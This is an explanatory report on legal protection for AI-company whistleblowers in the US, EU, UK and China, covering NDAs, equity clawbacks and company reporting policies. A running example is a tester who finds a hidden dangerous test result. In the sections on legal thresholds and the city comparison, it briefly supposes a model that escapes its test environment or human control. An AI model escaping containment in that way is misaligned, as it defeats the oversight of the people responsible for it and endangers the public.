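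The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an employee who turns out to be wrong about a violation or vulnerability only if the belief was reasonable as well as honest. The disclosure must also be a "lawful act", so an employee who broke the law to obtain or share the evidence could lose protection. These requirements are somewhat stricter than those described in Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which says that whistleblowers need only act in good faith and need not prove that anyone broke the law.

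An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the procedure that Congress created for aviation whistleblowers. If the Department of Labor has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and request a jury trial. This would limit the damage from slow investigations like the one into John Barnett's complaint against Boeing.

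Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before bringing a lawsuit. The six-year limit highlighted by The Legal 500 applies to the lawsuit. The aviation procedure allows 90 days for the complaint, and the bill does not set a different period. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining might therefore lose the claim.

Employees who win would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Ganz and Koch put median pay for Anthropic engineers at $557,000. At that rate, double back pay for a year out of work would be over $1.1 million, before any deduction for other earnings. The bill offers no reward for the report itself.

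No contract could waive these rights, and no employer could force an employee into private arbitration before the employee seeks relief. Senator Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements currently discourage AI employees from talking to the federal government. The bill would make such clauses unenforceable against protected reports. Unlike SB 53, it would not forbid companies to write them, so an employee who doesn't know the law may still obey one.

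### Why the bill has not passed

The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 organisations wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. Grassley then tried two ways to speed it up.

In June 2026, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, since Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. But many amendments that senators propose are never added to the bill. Sayidali and colleagues also say the amendment added contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered them.

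In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that skips the usual debate and recorded vote. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that a single senator can block such a request, and that senators from both parties blocked several bills before leaving to campaign. The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November, so Grassley's attempt evidently failed. The Legal 500 does not name anyone who objected, so it is unclear whether the obstacle was opposition to the protections or an unrelated dispute.

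The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and supporters have to reintroduce them. Grassley and Cassidy will lose their chairmanships because of the change of majority, but half of the bill's original sponsors were Democrats, so the proposal could plausibly return.

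### Other federal proposals

The Great American AI Act combines whistleblower protection with much wider regulation. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft from the Republican representative Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

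These duties could help whistleblowers even apart from the draft's own protections, because an employee who saw the company hide an incident could report it as a breach of federal law. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft shares several strengths with Grassley's bill but consider his the strongest proposal.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A developer might argue that this suspends SB 53, including its whistleblower clauses. General employment laws such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 seem safer because they do not single out AI. If the override did cover SB 53's whistleblower clauses, the draft could leave a Californian tester worse off unless its own protections were at least as strong.

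*The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, a July 2025 proposal from Anthropic, takes a narrower approach. It recommends making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its published safety framework. Existing whistleblower laws could then protect an employee who reported the lie. A court would only have to compare the company's statement with its conduct, which avoids any argument over what counts as dangerous. This approach would not help an employee whose company followed an inadequate framework and described it honestly.

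### The case for protecting reports of lawful danger

The disagreement between these laws and bills is mostly about whether an employee should need a suspected breach of law, a potential catastrophe, or only a substantial and specific danger. The argument for the last of these has six premises:

1. AI can seriously endanger the public without anyone breaking the law.
2. Employees often learn of the danger before anyone outside the company.
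3. Managers or officials could reduce the danger if they knew about it.
4. Some employees will stay silent if a warning could cost them their jobs.
5. A ban on retaliation would persuade some of them to speak.
6. The extra warnings would prevent more harm than they caused.

The first two points are fairly well supported, since few laws yet deal with AI's dangers and outsiders see little of a model under development. Legislators can prohibit only the dangers they have thought of, and the field changes so quickly that employees are likely to come across others. This limits the alternative of outlawing dangerous conduct so that employees can report breaches, which SB 53 already does in part.

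It is less certain that anyone could act on the warning. A manager can delay a release, but an attorney general who learns of a danger that breaks no law may have no power to stop it, and Congress could take years to change the law. This weakens the case for external reports, but an official can still warn other potential victims or question the company, and a report that seems to concern a lawful danger may turn out to reveal a violation.

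Some evidence suggests that insiders are reluctant to speak openly. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw what happened may have become more cautious.

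It is unclear how many employees a new law would persuade to speak. Those who fear missing promotions, or getting a reputation that follows them to the next company, may not trust a law that provides remedies only after a long case. But the premise of such a law requires only that some would speak.

The objections mainly concern the harm that extra warnings might cause. One is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a company or an employee to apply, but courts have interpreted the phrase for civil servants. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the head of the US Park Police had disclosed such a danger by telling *The Washington Post* that a parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents had increased. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how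 serious it would be.

Those factors are harder to apply to AI. The chief could point to accidents that had already happened. Someone who warns that a model may one day escape human control is describing a very serious harm, but may have little evidence of how likely it is or when it would happen. The tester's result is more specific, and it would be stronger evidence if the company planned to give the model access to the internet. Courts would probably disagree over some AI cases for years, leaving employees unsure whether the law protected them.

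SB 53 sets a threshold of 50 deaths but remains vague, because an employee has to judge whether the risk of reaching that number is foreseeable and material. Estimating the casualties of an event that has never happened may be harder than recognising a serious danger.

Companies also worry about losing secrets. A report about a biological weapons test could itself contain dangerous instructions, and model weights are worth billions of dollars to a rival. SB 53 and Grassley's bill avoid most of this risk by protecting reports to managers and officials but not to newspapers, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Some risk remains, since officials can leak reports or be hacked. Grassley's bill lets an employee go to any of the 535 members of Congress, and it would be safer with a designated office that can handle such material. Internal reports of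 danger expose no secrets to outsiders, so the worry about secrets is no reason to protect them only when they allege a breach of law.

Employees might also invent dangers, perhaps to hurt a rival or to make themselves hard to dismiss. A deliberate lie fails the reasonable-belief test in both SB 53 and Grassley's bill. A sincere concern raised just before a poor performance review is harder to deal with, because the company then needs strong evidence that it would have acted anyway, and managers may hesitate over a justified dismissal. The aviation procedure does little to deter weak claims, since it lets the Labor Department award an employer at most $1,000 in legal fees for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint. Congress could raise that limit, but a large penalty would also deter honest employees who are unsure whether a court will agree with them.

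## Protection in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

British law protects an employee who reports a danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, and French law protects reports of a threat to the public interest. The European Union's common rules cover only breaches of EU law, but they sometimes protect an employee of a private company who goes to the press. China restricts dismissal and encourages some reports to the authorities, but it could prosecute an AI employee who sends a warning abroad.

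### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers, which member states had to write into national law by December 2021. States may offer more protection.

The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection and the security of information systems. Conduct counts as a breach if it is unlawful or if it defeats the purpose of the rules. An employee could therefore report a developer that had found a loophole in a safety requirement, but could not use the directive to report a danger that no EU rule addresses. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the directive's scope.

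Contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff all have protection, as do colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within another three months. Each state must also designate authorities to receive reports, and employees may go straight to them. In justified cases, these authorities have up to six months to give feedback. Ganz and Koch think the belief that nobody will act is the main deterrent to whistleblowers, so they want American agencies to have similar deadlines.

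Under Article 15, an employee may disclose a breach publicly if at least one of these conditions is met:

- they reported it to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that it may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

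The reference to irreversible damage could matter for AI because a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. An employee who knew that a release was days away and would break EU law might not have to wait three months for an authority to reply before going public. Going public would be harder to justify if the model were still in a closed test environment.

The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal or a bad reference. The court presumes that the report caused the harm, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the employee must first show that the disclosure contributed to the harm.

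Whistleblowers who meet the directive's conditions are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A tester who sends an authority the relevant test logs is therefore much safer than one who copies the whole research folder. The immunity does not cover a separate crime committed to get the information, such as hacking a colleague's account. An employment contract cannot waive these rights.

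National laws on classified information and legal privilege still apply, so the directive gives no immunity to an employee who discloses a classified test done for a defence ministry, or a lawyer's privileged advice to the company.

### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), this protection began on 2 August 2026.

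The EU amended the act just before that date, but the protection still began on time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes many articles but not Article 87, which appears unaltered in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendments also kept the starting date of every obligation they did not specifically address.

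The amendments reduce what employees can report for now, because they give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Until those rules apply, failing to meet them is not a breach. The delay matters less at frontier developers, because their duties for general-purpose models already apply.

The act's definition of a general-purpose model may be a bigger problem for their staff, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that a model still being tested cannot breach the act. An employee could reply that the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, but would need some evidence that the company planned to release the model without fixing it.

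The EU's Code of Practice for these models partly fills this gap. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, explains that signatories promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, which include loss of control over a model. The person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information but doesn't have to allege a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta has declined. An employee probably couldn't sue over a broken promise in the code, though regulators could consider the broken promise when judging whether the company complies with the act.

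### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 it launched an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the developers it supervises. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says they can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

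Pingen reports that the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies, including the AI Office, on the same terms as those who report to national authorities.

The office also has a separate form for complaints from the public. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, complainants must identify themselves, so an employee who uses that form by mistake gives up anonymity.

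AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, a nonprofit Koch founded to support AI whistleblowers, advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a disinterested source. It acknowledges that it can't verify how well the safeguards work in practice.

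A report can lead to action because the Commission may demand documents from a developer, test its model and ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, the office's officials can inspect the developer's premises in the EU and question staff.

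### Using the tool from California

An employee in California can use the tool but gets no EU protection against retaliation. AIWI says this protection covers people whose contracts fall under EU law, which in practice means the employment law of a member state.

American law may not protect the report either. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient. California's section 1102.5 protects reports to a "government or law enforcement agency" but does not specify whether this includes foreign agencies. It also requires the report to concern a breach of American law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not be enough.

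The employee could also report the same facts to California's attorney general as a suspected breach of SB 53. That report would be protected, but the company could still say it had dismissed the employee for contacting Brussels, much as Boeing said it dismissed its auditors for contacting the press. AIWI points out that an employee who uses the European tool may still qualify for SEC protection, but only by reporting separately to the SEC that the company misled its shareholders.

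The Californian employee therefore depends mainly on anonymity, which offers little protection if only a few people saw the test result. The main reason to take the risk is that the AI Office has specialist staff and powers over the developer. It can demand documents from any company that sells its models in the EU, although it can't search an office in San Francisco.

### Guja, Halet and the right to go to the press

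Whistleblowers in Europe can also rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees freedom of expression. The convention binds 46 countries, including the UK and every EU member. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights set out a test for applying Article 10 to whistleblowers, which it developed in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

Iacob Guja headed the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He gave a newspaper two letters, one of which showed a senior politician pressuring prosecutors over a case against four police officers, and the office dismissed him. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. He lost his job, and a court fined him €1,000.

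The court weighed six factors and found that both countries had violated Article 10.

| Factor | *Guja* | *Halet* |
|---|---|---|
| Were there other effective channels? | No: Moldovan law provided none, and Guja's superiors had not acted on the letters | No: the tax practices were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so only the press could raise the alarm effectively |
| Was the information authentic? | Yes | Yes |
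| Did the whistleblower act in good faith? | Yes: he sought no personal gain and had no grudge | Yes: he sought no profit and did not aim to harm PwC |
| How much did it matter to the public? | A great deal: it concerned political interference in criminal justice | A great deal: it added to a continuing debate about how multinationals avoid tax |
| How much harm did it do? | It could damage confidence in the prosecutors, but the public interest was greater | It hurt PwC's reputation and its clients' confidentiality, but the public interest was greater |
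| How severe was the punishment? | Dismissal, the heaviest sanction available | Dismissal and a criminal conviction, which together could deter others |

*Halet* is the more useful case for AI employees because the disclosed conduct was legal. The court said that the public interest can cover legal but reprehensible conduct, and even information that contributes to a debate about whether a practice harms the public, though the case for disclosure is generally weaker here than for illegal acts. It also rejected the Luxembourg courts' view that information must be new to justify a leak. An employee who disclosed real test results about a known type of danger could therefore still contribute something of value.

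The fifth factor might count against an AI employee who published technical details as well as the finding, because those details could do far more harm than tax returns.

The remedy is also slow, because whistleblowers must first go through their national courts. Halet won €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs more than ten years after he contacted the journalist. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind governments rather than companies, so an employee dismissed by a private developer would have to argue that the national courts had failed to protect their freedom of expression.

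### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the directive's deadline and still relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include past, present or likely danger to someone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of information about such a danger.

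A breach of a legal obligation also qualifies, including an obligation under foreign law. A tester at Google DeepMind in London could therefore report a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act.

The word "likely" could cause difficulty. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a predicted breach of the law, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. A company could argue that a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster is therefore not "likely" to endanger anyone. But only the danger has to be likely, not the disaster, and people exposed to a 5% chance of death are already in danger in the ordinary sense of the word.

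The conditions become stricter as the disclosure moves further from the employer:

1. Telling the employer requires nothing more than the conditions above.
2. Telling a "prescribed person", a regulator or other recipient on an official list, requires a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that recipient's remit.
3. Telling anyone else, such as a journalist, also requires that the worker isn't acting for personal gain and that the disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances. The worker must normally have told the employer or a prescribed person already, or reasonably fear retaliation for doing so. If no prescribed person covers the matter, a reasonable fear that the employer would hide or destroy evidence is enough.
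4. If the matter is exceptionally serious, the worker can go public without having met the conditions about earlier reports, retaliation or evidence. The disclosure must still be reasonable, and the worker must believe it is true and not be seeking personal gain.

No entry on the official list appears to cover AI safety specifically. When the government extended the list in June 2025, it added departments that enforce sanctions but not the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The Information Commissioner can receive reports about personal data, Ofcom about online safety, and the Health and Safety Executive about some dangers that work activities pose to the public. Members of Parliament can receive reports on any matter that another recipient on the list covers.

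A worker who tells the AI Security Institute about a dangerous model therefore has to meet the same conditions as one who tells a newspaper. The institute is still the safer choice, because tribunals consider who received the information when deciding whether a disclosure was reasonable. The government could remove the uncertainty without a new act of Parliament by adding the institute to the list.

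A confidentiality clause, including one in a settlement agreement, is void if it would prevent a protected disclosure. The act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under official-secrets law.

Recent reform has done little for AI employees. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of subjects that workers may report, with effect from April 2026. Bills by Baroness Kramer and the MP Mary Robinson would have created an Office of the Whistleblower, which might have given AI employees a single body to approach, but they lapsed.

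### China

China has no general whistleblower statute for private companies, but its Labour Contract Law allows dismissal only on listed grounds. These include a serious breach of company rules, which could cover sharing a confidential test result. An employee dismissed unlawfully can seek reinstatement or double the usual severance pay.

Several Chinese laws encourage people to report problems to the state. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss staff or cut their pay for reporting safety problems, but it mainly concerns accidents at places such as mines and factories, so it may not cover a dangerous AI model. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report a threat to network security and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or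 major hidden dangers. The reference to dangers suggests that a report need not allege a crime, but the document was policy guidance and gave employees no clear right to sue.

Official encouragement is also unreliable. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness in December 2019, and police reprimanded him for spreading false information. After he died of Covid-19, a government inquiry found the reprimand improper.

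The legal danger grows if the information leaves China. The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret. Giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases can bring a life sentence, and courts may impose the death penalty if the harm is particularly grave. Supplying trade secrets to a foreign organisation has also been a crime since 2021, so an employee could face prosecution even if the test result was only a trade secret.

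Some AI staff may also be unable to leave China. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and this restriction can continue for a period after they leave those jobs. Other limits seem to be informal. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

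Both reports relied largely on unnamed people, and neither establishes how many employees the limits affect. But Chinese law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if they believe the departure could harm national security, so an employee might be unable to go abroad to seek asylum.

### The example employee in Paris, London and Beijing

Suppose the tester does the same job in each of these cities under a local contract and finds the same omission in the company's safety report.

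In Paris, the tester could report both the model's flaw and the omission, because French law protects reports of a threat to the public interest. Reporting to the AI Office would be safest if the tester suspected a breach of the AI Act, for example if the company had also left the result out of documents the office had requested. Omitting it from a public report might not be a breach.

In London, the tester could tell the manager that the model endangers people and that someone may have deliberately concealed the danger. Reporting it to the authorities would be harder, because no listed recipient clearly covers the subject.

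In Beijing, if the tester complained to the manager, only the ordinary rules on dismissal would protect them. A report to China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, might receive some confidentiality if it concerned network security, as a report about a model that can get out of its test environment arguably would. Telling anyone abroad could lead to prison.

The table compares the protection that local law would give each disclosure.

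| Recipient | Paris | London | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Only the general rules on dismissal |
| National authority | Yes | Yes, if the authority is on the official list for that subject | Limited and uncertain |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for a suspected breach of the AI Act | Only under the stricter conditions for outsiders | No, and possibly a crime |
| METR | Doubtful | Only under the stricter conditions for outsiders | No, and possibly a crime |
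| Newspaper | If the danger is urgent, or official channels have failed or would probably fail | Only under the stricter conditions for outsiders | No, and possibly a crime |

The tester in Paris might not be protected for talking privately to METR, an outside evaluator, because the directive covers only reports inside the company, reports to authorities and public disclosures. In an emergency, the tester might have better protection for publishing the result than for asking an expert privately whether it was sound.

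## Non-disclosure agreements, equity and company reporting policies

Most employees of AI companies sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join, promising not to share confidential information during the job or afterwards. Many also agree to settle disputes in private arbitration, which keeps the evidence out of open court. When they leave, the company may offer a separation agreement that pays severance if they give up their legal claims against it. Some of these agreements add a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even if every fact in it is already public.

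Pay in company shares makes these promises expensive to break. Suppose a company grants an engineer $2 million in shares that vest, or become the engineer's property, in equal parts over four years. An engineer dismissed after two years would lose half the shares, worth $1 million when granted, plus any later rise in their value. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff are employed at will and could lose lucrative future payouts this way.

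An unlisted company has some power over former staff even after their shares vest, because they often can't sell until the company arranges a sale, and it may decide who takes part. Anthropic has now listed, so its staff should depend less on its goodwill once any temporary restrictions on selling have ended. OpenAI's staff don't yet have that freedom.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and forbade them to reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity. In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers money that the employee has not yet earned, but OpenAI was threatening to take back equity that employees had already earned as pay.

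Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. His equity was worth nearly $2 million, which he said was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote online that he had given it up so he could criticise the company in future.

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Days later, Vox published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity, though his signature doesn't prove that he had noticed the clause. The documents also let the company exclude former staff from share sales, which could leave them with equity they couldn't sell.

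In late May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement, so Kokotajlo would keep his. It also released former employees from their non-disparagement promises unless the promise was mutual. Those it released could now criticize OpenAI, but they still could not share its confidential information.

OpenAI has kept that exception. In November 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree to them. Anthropic publicly gave up such clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to a separate assessment by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

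### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint to the SEC

The employees who complained to the SEC in July 2024 objected to OpenAI's consent requirement. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to SEC awards. Transformer reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule bans impeding reports to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report.

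The SEC can fine a company under the rule without showing that it silenced anyone. In its first such case, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without approval. The SEC knew of no one whom the statement had silenced. OpenAI's reversal in May therefore didn't settle whether its earlier agreements had broken the rule.

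The SEC can also penalise companies that are not publicly listed. In 2023, the privately held energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made employees give up SEC whistleblower awards. The largest penalty so far is probably the $18 million that a J.P. Morgan subsidiary paid in January 2024 over agreements that restricted its clients rather than its employees, and even a penalty of that size would be small for OpenAI.

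The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the OpenAI complaint. It normally keeps investigations confidential and can close one without saying why, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that the agreements were lawful. Its priorities have also changed since 2024. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm memo, counts only one AI-related fraud case under the current chairman, Paul Atkins, and says that whistleblower awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. Restrictive contracts are a different kind of case from fraud, but neither figure suggests that the SEC is eager to penalize AI companies.

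The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. A company could allow every such report and still forbid its staff from telling a journalist that a model is dangerous. Employees generally can't sue under the rule themselves, so they depend on the SEC to enforce it.

### Which terms still bind an employee

SB 53 overrides contracts that prevent protected disclosures, so courts will not enforce confidentiality clauses, or clauses that require the company's consent first, against such disclosures. Courts have reached similar results under less explicit statutes. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to enforce settlement terms that stopped employees from talking to the agency that investigates workplace discrimination.

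The law may protect an employee's report but not everything the employee copied to support it. Mary Cafasso took nearly 11 gigabytes of files from a defence contractor, General Dynamics C4 Systems, before suing under the False Claims Act. The company claimed that she had broken her confidentiality agreement, and in 2011 a federal appeals court agreed. The judges saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers but thought it would not cover such indiscriminate copying. As under the EU directive, it is safer to take only the relevant test logs. Federal law also gives limited immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer.

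Confidentiality clauses usually bind an employee who goes to the press or to an evaluator the company has not approved. The company can ask a court for damages or an order against further disclosure, and can dismiss the employee if they still work there. The employee could argue that enforcing the clause would be against the public interest, but it is hard to predict whether an American court would accept that argument for a disclosure that no statute protects.

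Non-disparagement clauses can also bind former employees. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. Transformer reports that at a public event that autumn, she gestured to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook.

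California limits these clauses more than most states. Separation agreements there must let employees discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct they have reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. This could help a former tester who told a newspaper that a company had published a false safety report, although the company might argue that the report was not an act "in the workplace". It would not help a tester who said only that a model was dangerous.

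### What the companies' own policies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns. The three-page policy sent reports through the legal department, whose job is to defend the company. OpenAI replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026, shortly after Anthropic published a narrower policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs.

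For companies without a published policy, the main evidence is what they told the Future of Life Institute in November 2025. Meta did not answer. The others answered before SB 53 began requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, so they may have changed their systems since.

| Company | Published policy | Who may use it | Who handles a safety report | Anonymous reports | Disclosure outside the company |
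|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for it | The compliance team, with technical experts | Yes | Allowed to authorities and Congress; leaks to the media are misconduct |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Broadly protected, by its own account |
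| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Google staff | Not published | Yes, by its own account | Broadly protected, by its own account |
| xAI | No | xAI employees | Not published | Yes, by its own account, but with no specified technical safeguards | Only reports to a regulator |
| Meta | No | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Only OpenAI's policy is detailed enough to show what would happen to a report. OpenAI (2026) lets staff raise any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers or society, even if nobody has broken a law or a company rule. Staff can use an anonymous line, and the company says it has no way to identify those who do.

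OpenAI handles a safety concern less formally than an accusation of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to notify the person who raised it once the review is over. OpenAI describes this review as a check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, not as a formal investigation. Compliance can pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but it can also conclude that the right people have already considered the matter. AIWI praises the new deadlines without mentioning that they appear only in the procedure for misconduct.

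OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to outside authorities without telling the company first, and names Congress and the Californian attorney general's hotline. It classes leaking to the media and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute two months earlier. The institute had asked whether companies protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the broadest option, "full" protection, but its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose the same option, so their protection may also be narrower than it appears.

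Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about the officer go to the company's president. Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, but both recipients are senior executives with an interest in the company's reputation.

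The usefulness of a channel for reporting breaches of a company's framework depends on what the framework commits the company to. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Once a company drops a commitment, employees can no longer report a breach of it. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its policies also cover safety concerns that don't involve a rule violation, but it had not published those policies. xAI said that its policy explicitly covered only violations of law.

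None of these policies protects an employee as securely as a statute would. Courts sometimes treat a written policy as part of the employment contract, but American technology companies usually state that employment remains at will. AIWI warns that such a statement may make a company's promise not to retaliate unenforceable unless a law also forbids the retaliation. It notes, for example, that OpenAI appears to let all staff use the reporting channel it created for SB 53. However, SB 53 would still not cover an engineer outside the safety teams who used that channel.

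### Independent grades and what insiders think

AIWI judged that OpenAI's 2026 policy at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the earlier version. Among the remaining problems, the policy offers no appeal, and OpenAI promises only its EU staff that it will get their consent before revealing their identity. AIWI discussed its criticisms with OpenAI before publishing them, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy.

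The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored the whistleblowing policies of eight companies and gave all of them zero for the right to appeal and for measuring whether the system works. These scores are more informative than the companies' own answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. None of the four said that its policy specified concrete remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement.

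The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on governance and accountability. The best grade was a B, and four companies failed. For safety practices overall, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI failed. Both sets of grades cover much more than whistleblowing, so they are weak evidence of whether a company's reporting channel is safe to use.

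Much less is known about what employees think. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal from AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. It says that many do not know about, understand or trust their company's reporting system. The interviews can't show how common this is, because people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may well be more worried than their colleagues.

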